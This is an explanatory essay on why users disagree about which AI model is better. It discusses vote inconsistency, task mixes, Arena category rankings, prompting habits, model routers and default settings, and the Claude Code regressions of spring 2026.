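Few AI preference studies ask people to judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. One model wrote both answers, but only one answer drew on stored facts about the user. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 59% of those they had rated "slightly better".

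If a person picks their usual favorite with probability q each time, their two choices match with probability q² + (1 − q)². A match rate of 68% implies q = 0.8, so about one vote in five went against the voter's own usual preference. The true share is probably a little lower, because a change from a preference to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points either way, but it is wider because only ten people took part.

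These participants agreed with themselves about as often as two strangers agree in many of the studies above. But the studies used different answers, and agreement depends heavily on how close the answers are. To tell whether differences in taste add to disagreement, a study would have to measure both rates on the same pairs of answers.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes closest to separating real disagreement from chance. Its annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and after a substantial delay they rated some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Different annotators agreed most about how similar the answers were in form, and less about their meaning and overall similarity. Since each person's own ratings were steady, some of that disagreement may be lasting. But the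 annotators were rating similarity, not which answer was better, and some people may just give higher numbers than others, which would not affect a choice between two answers.

### Votes that express no settled preference

Someone who changes their mind after three days may have a weak preference or none at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should find out which is true before deciding how to combine people's votes. They draw on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered because they were asked.

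Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may differ next time. A measurement artifact comes from the procedure, for example when someone misreads the task. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

The evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave ratings out of 100. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, the same person scored near-identical items at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, this happened in 36% of 673 pairs. One PRISM participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to three chatbot replies to "Hello" that each contained a greeting and an offer of help. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is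 a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person gave identical exchanges different ratings. They called 57% of them non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences and only one case a genuine preference. These percentages don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends partly on content. They define a non-attitude as a response to something that gives no plausible basis for a preference, so an inconsistent rating of a greeting was almost certain to count as one. A person's ratings can also shift by 20 points without changing which of two answers is rated higher. Pairwise votes avoid that problem, though the 68% repeat rate suggests that they have other problems.

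Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers lean in one direction, so they don't cancel out over many votes as random answers would. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. A simpler explanation may be that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also considered inattention, but report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, and that a person who picks A 75% of the time has a real, if weak, preference for it.

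In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold a choice just after making it. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate" even though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

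The experiment is a good reason to distrust the explanations people give for their votes, but it is weaker evidence about the votes themselves. The page showed one answer alone, and the participants had little reason to suspect a trick or to remember text that didn't matter to them. Some of their explanations still described the answer they had originally chosen. Wu did not ask them to choose again, and many might have made the same choices. Paul, who has used B for months on his own lesson plans, would also be harder to fool.

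### Designs that can establish real disagreement

To show a difference in taste, a study needs several people to judge the same pairs with the model names hidden, and each person to judge some of those pairs again after a delay. If people agree with themselves more often than with each other, the gap measures lasting differences between them. If the two rates are equal, chance explains all the disagreement. If people repeat their own choice 80% of the time and match other people's 70% of the time, detecting that gap with 80% power takes roughly 300 repeated judgments and 300 comparisons between people, and more if a few people supply most of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 75 repeated judgments, about a quarter of the number needed in this example.

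A simpler version of this test uses existing votes. A researcher can split each user's votes at random into two halves, rank the models from each half, and check whether two rankings from the same user are more alike than rankings from different users. If the 115 Arena users all had identical tastes and tasks, the correlation would be about 0.17 both within and between users. A clearly higher correlation within users would show that they differ in some lasting way. The difference could be in their tasks, since Arena users write their own prompts.

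To separate real disagreement from chance, each user's own judgments have to be split into halves and compared. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI answers, instead split its pooled judgments into random halves and found that the halves correlated at 0.97 and 0.98. This shows that the average preference is stable, but it would be just as stable if the annotators belonged to two opposed camps.

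Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated judgments cannot show whether two people have different preferences or only interpret the question differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both will be consistent and will keep disagreeing, even if they would choose the same answer if they shared a definition. Researchers can check for this by giving both people one definition and having them judge the pairs again.

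## Different users bring different tasks

Ines and Paul could reach opposite verdicts and both be right, even if they wanted the same things from an answer. Suppose they share tastes and settings, and model A wins 60% of coding comparisons and 40% of writing ones. Four in five of Ines's tasks are code for the shop, and the rest are newsletters. Paul's mix is the reverse: mostly lesson plans, with a little code for the class website. In the long run, A's win rates are

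Ines: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Paul: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

so Ines should choose A and Paul should choose B.

The same sum works for any number of task types. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the shares of each type in a user's work, and w₁, w₂ and so on are A's win rates on them, then A's win rate for that user is

W = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + m₃w₃ + …

A is the better model for that user if W is above 50%. If A led on every type of task, W would be above 50% for everyone, so users can only get opposite rankings if A leads on some types and trails on others. Their mixes must also fall on opposite sides of a break-even point. With just coding and writing, the break-even share of coding is

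m* = (0.5 − w_writing) / (w_coding − w_writing)

which is 50% in this example. The gap between two users' win rates is the difference in their coding shares times the difference between A's two win rates, here 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. The table shows how A's overall win rate changes with other advantages.

| Share of coding | A wins 60% of coding, 40% of writing | A wins 70% of coding, 45% of writing | A wins 52% of coding, 48% of writing |
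|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 45% | 48% |
| 20% (Paul) | 44% | 50% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 80% (Ines) | 56% | 65% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 60% | 70% | 52% |

The shares can represent the importance of tasks instead of their number. If code is a fifth of Paul's tasks but half of what matters to him, the two models in the first example are equally good for him.

Chance still makes it hard to tell whether two users really differ. After twenty tasks each, Ines at 56% and Paul at 44% would name opposite winners about 44% of the time, compared with 29% for Omar and Lena, who don't really differ. Ines would need about 540 comparisons to establish a 56% win rate. Testing code and writing separately would take about 190 comparisons each, because the gap between the models is wider within each type of task. She would also learn which model to use for each.

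### How much task mixes differ

The mix of tasks varies a lot between products. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, published in September 2025, put programming at about 4% of messages on its consumer plans. In the same month, Anthropic's Economic Index put computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, at 36% of conversations with Claude. The two companies used different categories, and OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counted conversations, but these differences probably don't explain a ninefold gap. Some of the gap may exist because programmers choose Claude.

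Arena's mix is closer to Claude's. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) analyzed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. If A won 60% of the votes on those prompts and 40% of the rest, it would win 46% of all votes, and Arena would rank B first even though Ines would still be better off with A.

Some Arena visitors seem to be testing the models rather than using them for work. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. In another 205, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". The researchers warn that such prompts can distort rankings, but they account for only about 1% of votes, so the distortion is probably small.

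Gârbacea and colleagues found large differences in what individual users asked about. They used a program to describe each prompt from their 115 Arena users as a blend of ten topics, then averaged the blends for each user.

A task mix is much easier to measure than a personal ranking. If 20% of a user's work is coding, an estimate of that share from 59 prompts will typically be off by about five percentage points. If A's win rates on coding and on other tasks are 20 points apart, that error shifts the estimate of W by only one point. Estimating W directly from 59 votes gives a typical error of 6.5 points. Someone choosing a model for their own work could therefore count their own tasks and use a large crowd's win rates for each type of task, as long as the crowd judges answers roughly as they would.

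### Where the ranking changes with the task

Jung and colleagues sorted the Arena prompts into 53 categories, ranked the models within each one by win rate, and compared each ranking with the overall ranking. The correlation was highest, above 0.93, for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. It was lowest for data processing and analysis (0.60), the visible parts of websites (0.70), and simple queries and quick facts (0.76).

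Chance lowers these correlations, as it did for the personal rankings. The average category had about 1,900 decisive votes (those that weren't ties), so each model appeared about 70 times. If the models' strengths again have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, chance alone would lower the correlation to about 0.9. Correlations above 0.93 are therefore no evidence of a different ranking. Chance could explain data processing's correlation of 0.60 only if that category had about 220 decisive votes, far fewer than average, or if the models were much closer in strength. The researchers repeated the sorting with different numbers of clusters and mostly found the same prompts in the categories that diverged most. But they reused the same votes, so a chance pattern would also have reappeared.

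Two results are hard to explain by chance. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Chance errors should affect each model separately, so three models from one developer rising together suggests a real strength. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Its z-score was above 8, which implies that it won only about half its votes on other subjects. Someone who used AI mainly for algebra could reasonably have called it the best model available.

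Even in mathematics, voters don't judge answers on correctness alone. Jung and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash check the answers to problems with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 pairs of answers on which the two checkers agreed. In the 23% of pairs with one right answer and one wrong one, voters chose the right answer only 74% of the time. When both answers were right, as in 67% of pairs, voters still chose a winner 56% of the time. Minimax-m1 ranked fourth for accuracy, so its first place reflected something besides correct answers.

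A category ranking on political and historical disputes can depend on the voters' own views. Answers that took a side won 54% of 81 decisive votes against answers that presented several viewpoints, with a margin of error from 44% to 65%. Kimi-k2-0711-preview fell 16 places on such prompts, more than any other model. Jung and colleagues found that the model took sides unusually often, but a typical model had only about 44 answers in this set, so the fall could easily be luck.

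Differences in tasks probably can't explain the most extreme reports of personal disagreement. In 50 of the 53 categories, the correlation with the overall ranking was at least 0.76, so even someone who worked entirely in one of them would usually get a ranking similar to everyone else's. Most people's work spans several categories, which should bring their rankings even closer to the overall one. But the correlation covers 53 models, some strong and some weak, so it can be high even if the top models, which most buyers are choosing between, rank quite differently from one category to another.

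Broad categories may also hide differences between tasks. "Mathematics", for example, covers both a discount calculation and a number theory proof. Jung and colleagues also divided the prompts into 400 finer groups, but a typical model has only about nine decisive votes in each, so these rankings are nearly as noisy as the personal ones.

### Recent models that tie on average

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also publishes versions for particular subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). A programmer and a mathematician could therefore choose different models and both cite benchmarks in support, although the gaps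 are only a few points.

A newer version of Astra seems to have the same weakness. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of 206 tasks but called it bad at software engineering. Their overall result depends on which fields they included. They chose 11 in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. A town clerk would presumably want different weights. Each field has only about 19 tasks on average, so the result for any one field is less certain than the overall result.

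The gap can be much wider on an organization's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and no model met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Someone choosing a model for Epoch's work would clearly prefer Fable 5.2.

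The score is the share of checklist items that the model's work satisfied, using the items for judging a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*, on the October round). That round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, roughly the background a new employee would get, and one attempt per task.

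With so few tasks and one attempt at each, luck could explain a fairly large gap. On 11 tasks, a 17-point difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only if the standard deviation of the gap across tasks were less than about 25 points. The October results make luck a little less likely, because the Claude model again did better on Epoch's work than its index score would suggest. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on Epoch's work that month, although Fable scored 166 on the index and Astra scored 169.

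The choice of tasks affected these averages too. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it and GPT-6 Astra 50%, including it as a twelfth, equally weighted task would have turned the tie into a lead of about four points for Fable. Dropping a task that a model already does well makes sense for tracking what AI still can't do, but a company that makes many charts would want it counted.

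Tasks also differ in difficulty. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is no better than the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is better on difficult, complex or long tasks. This is one person's judgment, but it would explain how one user can report a clear improvement and another no change, with both reports accurate. If Fable won 70% of comparisons on hard tasks and 50% on easy ones, a user with 5% hard tasks would see it win 51% overall, and would need nearly 20,000 comparisons to confirm the lead. A user with half hard tasks would see it win 60%, which about 190 comparisons would confirm.

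### When users stop comparing

Outside Arena, people use the model they already prefer for their work, so they know little about how the others would have done. If Ines sends all her code to A, she won't notice when an update makes B better at it. She then judges B by newsletters and what she remembers from the week she tested both.

Trying a second model only when the first one fails is even more misleading. Suppose A and B are equally good. Each solves 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and a user's work is half easy and half hard. The user gives everything to A first, and A solves 65%. Six in seven of the tasks A fails are hard, so B solves only 47% of the tasks it gets. This user will conclude that A is better, while a user who starts with B will conclude the opposite, and both will become surer with more use. Some people may instead prefer the second model, because they remember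 it solving tasks the first one failed and forget that they never tried it on the rest of their work.

To avoid this, a user can occasionally give both models the same task, chosen before seeing how either does. Ten such tasks are too few to confirm a 55% difference, but they can reveal a large difference in work the user had stopped giving to the other model, such as minimax-m1's 82% in mathematics.

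### Predicting a ranking from someone's prompts

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method Arena's researchers published in 2025, predicts how models would rank on a single prompt. The researchers trained a language model on Arena votes to read a prompt and give every model a strength score. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts any two models' scores into the chance that one beats the other on that prompt.

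Ines could run her last hundred prompts through it and average the predicted win rates. This is the weighted sum from the start of this section, with each prompt treated as its own category and weighted at one hundredth. She wouldn't need broad categories such as "mathematics" or any votes of her own. But most prompts appear in the votes only once, if at all, so the predictions depend on how people voted on similar prompts. They will probably be least reliable for unusual work, where a general leaderboard is also least useful.

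A system can use the same predictions to send each prompt to the model most likely to win it. In January 2025, a system that did this took first place on Arena's leaderboard. That would have been hard if one model had been best at everything, so it is fairly good evidence that the leading models of the time had different strengths. It doesn't show how large those differences are among today's models.

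Jung and colleagues built a simpler tool that lets users choose the weights themselves. The user selects categories of Arena prompts, sets the importance of each, and sees the ranking change. Users can click on a category to see sample prompts, so a teacher can check whether "history" means school essays or arguments about geopolitics. In one of the researchers' invented examples, a team building a tutoring app removes software prompts and gives more weight to explanations suited to the audience. The team then finds that one of its two leading models is stronger in mathematics and physics, and the other in languages.

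Ten people with experience building or evaluating AI models tried the tool in 45-minute sessions. Their comments suggest it made the leaderboard easier to interpret. To test whether it leads to better choices, researchers would need to give people the reweighted ranking, have them compare the models blind on their own new tasks, and check whether the reweighted ranking predicts their votes better than the general one.

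Both Prompt-to-Leaderboard and the reweighting tool predict what the average Arena voter would choose for a given type of task. If Ines and Paul entered the same hundred prompts, they would get the same ranking, even though Ines wants only the corrected code and Paul wants the reasoning too.

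## Different prompts and settings under the same model name

Two people who give the same task to the same two models may still prefer different ones because they write different prompts. If Ines and Paul both asked about the same broken checkout page, model A could easily win with her detailed description and lose with his single line. Ines also uses the paid versions of both models, which may be different systems from the free ones Paul uses.

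### How people test models on their own prompts

Many people call this kind of private comparison "vibe-testing". In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about it. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model, most often by trying tasks from their own work or reading two models' answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted the way they work. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Nearly all the volunteers were AI specialists or other technical users, so the figures don't describe the general public.

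The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons: 20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. They had language models pick out each test, checked the results by hand and sorted the testers' choices into two lists. The first covers tasks and prompts, such as how hard the task is, how much background testers supply, which audience they name and how tightly they restrict the answer. The second covers the standards they use to judge the answer, including correctness, clarity, tone and whether they can use it as it stands. These standards depend largely on taste. The researchers chose the 40 comparisons for variety, so the collection can't show how common each choice is.

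### An experiment with four kinds of programmer

Itzhak and colleagues then varied the prompts and the standards separately. They wrote profiles of four users: a beginner who wants clear explanations, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher, and an advanced developer who wants concise answers. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 100 short Python problems from a standard test the way each user might have asked them. As a control, they made versions with new wording but no information about the user.

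In one problem, the task is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, the user says they are learning Python for a statistics course and asks for a plain explanation before each block of code, a recap at the end and some small experiments to try. In the developer's version, the user asks for the finished code and a very brief note on the idea and its efficiency.

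LLM judges stood in for the users. If only one model's program passed the automated tests, that model won. Otherwise, a judge read the user's profile and compared the two answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's work. The researchers weighted each quality by its importance to that user. Ties were rare, and the table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company.

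| Prompts | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Control rewrites | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| Personalized | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

With personalized prompts, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every comparison for the beginner to winning about three in four. The control rewrites barely changed the result, so the difference came from what the personalized prompts added. By default, GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B writes like a tutor, so only GPT-OSS-20B gives a lesson when a beginner types just the problem. If the beginner asks for a lesson, both models give one, and the judges usually preferred GPT-5.1's.

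The personalized prompts also reduced disagreement among the four users. With the original prompts, the judges compared the same answers for every user, yet GPT-5.1's win rate ranged from 1% to 91% depending on the profile. With personalized prompts, it ranged from 43% to 77%. In each of the three other pairs of models tested, the original prompts split the four users, while the personalized ones put the same model ahead for all four, sometimes only narrowly. Some disagreements that look like differences in taste may therefore arise because people don't tell the model what they want.

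People have not confirmed the 77%, though. Six graduate students judged 32 comparisons with the model names hidden, but none of these compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time, but the researchers had only included comparisons on which at least two LLM judges agreed. On the eight comparisons with personalized prompts, the students agreed with the LLM judges 50% of the time and with each other only 40% of the time. Some admitted to skimming the longer answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the LLM judges' instructions could also change which of four models came first.

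GPT-5.1 was also a competitor, the writer of the personalized prompts and one of the three judges. Leaving out both competitors as judges lowered the beginner figure only from 77% to 72%. But when another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, the figure fell to 40%. The change of judges can explain only part of that fall. Even if GPT-5.1 had voted for itself every time in the main experiment, the other two judges would have averaged about (3 × 77 − 100) / 2 ≈ 66%. The remaining 26 points or so probably come from the prompts, which means the winner for the same imaginary beginner depended on which model wrote them.

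Adding just one to three words, such as asking for a "simple" function, raised the beginner figure from 3% to 16%. A profile built from a real beginner's Reddit posts raised GPT-5.1's win rate on 25 problems from 4% to 68%. The size of the effect therefore looks unreliable, but its direction looks fairly reliable, at least for LLM judges and short coding problems.

### Habits that fit one model

People adapt their prompts to the model they use, usually without intending to. They reword a prompt that got a poor answer, then reuse the wording that worked. After a few months, their prompts contain many reminders that correct that model's faults and omit whatever it does without being told. When they try a rival, they test it with prompts that fit the old model. If model A rambles and Ines always writes "be very brief", she may get a useful paragraph from A and a single unhelpful line from model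 B.

Developers warn their customers about this. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7, it said that the model follows instructions literally where earlier models read them loosely or skipped parts, so old prompts can produce unexpected results and users should adjust them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has a separate guide for each current Claude model. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic also removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding product, for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on coding tests. Most of those instructions had evidently become unnecessary, although the result doesn't show that they were harmful.

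*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a December 2023 experiment that measured this effect in image generators. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in ten attempts. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model silently rewriting their prompts. Participants didn't know which version they had. A program scored how closely each image matched the target.

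People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Jahani and colleagues then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which is roughly what happens when someone switches models and keeps their old prompts. This produced only 0.0084 of the improvement, about half. The rest came from the way people had adapted their prompts to the newer model, though the estimate for this part is imprecise, since the reported p-value of 0.024 implies a range from about 0.001 to 0.015. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2.

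The participants had no long-standing habits to unlearn, and image generators in 2023 were very different from today's chatbots, so the 50% split may not apply here. But suppose it does, and Ines would see a new model win 60% of comparisons, a lead of 0.4 logits, once she had learned to prompt it. With her old prompts, she would see half that lead, or a 55% win rate, and would need about 780 comparisons instead of 190 to detect it, by which time most people would have given up on the new model.

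Prompting habits can also lead people with the same tasks and tastes to prefer different models. Suppose Omar has used A for a year and Lena has used B, so each writes prompts that suit the model they know. The two models are equally good when the prompts suit them, and each loses 0.2 logits when the prompts suit the other. A would win 55% of Omar's comparisons and 45% of Lena's. After twenty tasks each, they would name opposite winners 41% of the time, compared with 34% if neither had such habits. More testing would not remove this bias, and neither would hiding the model names, because the bias is in the prompts. Arena sends the same text to both models, which treats them equally only if the text suits them equally.

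Studies of automatically tuned prompts give mixed evidence about how much users lose when they switch models but keep their prompts. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested models with prompts tuned for other models. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that such transfers were mostly neutral or harmful on a test of logical inference, with an average loss of 1.4%. About 90% of the individual answers stayed the same. A prompt tuned for one model is thus often harmless or even useful to another. However, both studies compared the borrowed prompt with the model's ordinary prompt. Measuring what users lose by switching would require comparing it with a prompt tuned for the new model.

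Someone who pastes an unfinished conversation into a rival model also gives it the first model's answers. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured the effect of switching models mid-conversation. For some pairs, the success rate fell by six to eight percentage points, such as when Claude Haiku continued a conversation that GPT-5-nano had begun.

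Whether to rewrite the prompts before a comparison depends on what the user wants to find out. Ines should rewrite hers if she plans to use the new model for a year. A company with thousands of stored prompts that nobody will revise should test them as they are.

### How much the wording matters by itself

Omar and Lena's prompts could also differ in trivial ways, such as typos or word order. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small edits to benchmark questions without changing their meaning, such as adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks, or having a model paraphrase the question. A single edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

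That figure includes any change of order, even a swap of two adjacent models out of six, which still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. For questions without worked examples, the correlations ranged from about 0.65 for the most disruptive changes to about 0.9 for the mildest. Each question was run only once, so some of the reordering is due to chance.

Prompt changes also affected more capable models, though not equally. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing reduced Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7, so a paraphrase could have changed the gap between them by about five points. However, Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made it more sensitive to prompt changes than the version many people use.

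Some of this fragility may come from automatic scoring, which often marks a correct answer as wrong because it comes in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 versions of the instructions on several benchmarks. On one science test, the rankings of four open models correlated at only 0.30 between versions under the usual scoring, but at 0.92 when an LLM judge decided whether each answer was right. Human readers can recognize a correct answer in an unusual form, so the 0.92 figure is closer to what users experience. Still, when people checked a sample of the answers, they found that correctness changed with the wording on 27% of questions.

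In the vibe-testing experiment, the control rewrites changed the win rate by at most eight points for any user or pair of models. Typos and chance phrasing also vary from prompt to prompt, so their effects should largely average out over many tasks, while a user's prompting habits push every comparison in the same direction. Lasting disagreements between users are therefore more likely to come from what their prompts consistently ask for or leave out than from the exact wording.

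### One name, several systems

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 with an automatic switcher that decided whether a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length should answer each prompt. The switcher failed for part of the first day. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025), presumably because hard prompts had gone to the fast model. Some users were also upset about losing GPT-4o, so the failure doesn't explain the whole public reaction.

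OpenAI said it would adjust how the switcher chose a model, show people which model was answering, and make it easier to ask for longer reasoning. But people using GPT-5 could get very different systems even when the switcher worked. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2025) quoted business professor Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that GPT-5 came first in one independent ranking at high effort but below the older GPT-4.1 at minimal effort. People who didn't pay, or didn't know which version to select, sometimes got one of the best systems available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within a single conversation.

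The weighted sum that combines task types also works for a switcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slow model wins 65% of comparisons with a rival and the fast one wins 45%. If a share r of someone's prompts goes to the slow model, the overall win rate is

W = 65% × r + 45% × (1 − r)

which is above 50% when r is above a quarter. If half of Ines's prompts go to the slow model, she sees GPT-5 win 55% of the time. Paul writes short, simple prompts, and only a tenth of his go there, so he sees 47%. On a day when the switcher sends everything to the fast model, Ines's figure drops to 45% and Paul hardly notices.

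When users can choose, most seem to keep the default. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that most users stayed at medium even after Anthropic added notices and a selector to show them they could change the setting. The default may also not be the model people have read about. *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to its product for office work, says that the default was Claude Sonnet 5 and that users had to select the stronger Fable 5 themselves. Two colleagues could compare notes on "Claude" without noticing that they used different models.

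Published test results can have the same problem. Romanou and colleagues say that many researchers run GPT-5 with minimal reasoning because of limited computing power. A subscriber who reads those results may conclude that the benchmark underrates the model, when it tested the model at a weaker setting.

Other settings work by changing the prompt. Custom instructions are text the user writes once and the product adds to every conversation. Memory adds facts from earlier chats. If Paul's stored facts include his pupils' ages and the course they follow, then "plan a lesson on the Corn Laws" is a much more detailed request in the product he has used for a year than in one he opened this morning. A user who switches products leaves those facts behind, which favors the old product in any comparison. Access to tools also matters, since a model that can search the web may give today's train times,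 while the same model without search can only guess.

Most comparisons of models leave out memory and custom instructions, so it is hard to say how large these effects are. But two results suggest that even a short standing instruction can matter. In the DALL-E experiment, the silent rewriting was meant to improve people's prompts, but it removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, partly by adding details nobody had asked for. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between actions to 25 words. It lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by 3% on one coding evaluation. Many users have probably written similar custom instructions.

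### When users say a model has got worse

Users of every major chatbot sometimes complain that it has got worse, while others reply that it works as well as ever, and both can be right. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public record of faults, shows that the company investigated such complaints in September 2025, found several causes and had taken measures against each by 12 September.

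How noticeable a fault is depends on how it is spread across users. Suppose 1% of requests get a bad answer and each user makes 100 requests. If the bad answers are spread at random, 63% of users will see at least one, but most of those will see only one or two and put it down to bad luck. If the same 1% of users get all the bad answers, they will find the product useless and everyone else will find it normal. Someone who asks ten friends would then have a 90% chance of hearing that none of them has noticed a problem.

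The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 had causes of the second kind. Anthropic traced them to three separate changes:

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | People who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Some people who returned to a session after more than an hour |
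| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | People using the product on those days |

The second change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead it deleted reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working without any record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions. A programmer who resumed a session after a long lunch could have these problems for the rest of that session, while a colleague who started a new session for each job had none. The bug also made usage limits run out faster, which led to separate complaints. An unrelated change to the display prevented the bug in most command-line sessions, which helped hide it from the company's own testers.

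Because the three changes affected different people at different times, together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems. The company thanked users who had sent specific, reproducible examples.

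Willison (2026) commented that two months of complaints were "grounded in real problems", though the models themselves were not to blame. Users were right that their results had got worse, but anyone who concluded that Anthropic had switched to a weaker model was wrong. Anthropic made one of the changes deliberately, lowering the default effort to cut waiting times, and explained this in the product. The company has since called that the wrong tradeoff.

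Some complaints can be mistaken even when faults are confirmed. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks and never changes. A user with twenty tasks a week will average four failures, but in any given week about 9% of users will have seven or more. Among 100,000 users, that is nearly 9,000 people with some reason to think the model has declined. None of Anthropic's three faults affected people with up-to-date software between 10 and 16 April, but the complaints probably continued that week.

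Some real faults are also too small for one person to detect. If the instruction to keep answers short lowered success from 60% to 57%, a user would need about 4,300 tasks before the change and 4,300 after it to detect the difference with 80% power, and the instruction lasted four days. Users could see that answers had got shorter, but anyone who claimed from their own results that the code had got worse was probably guessing, though correctly.

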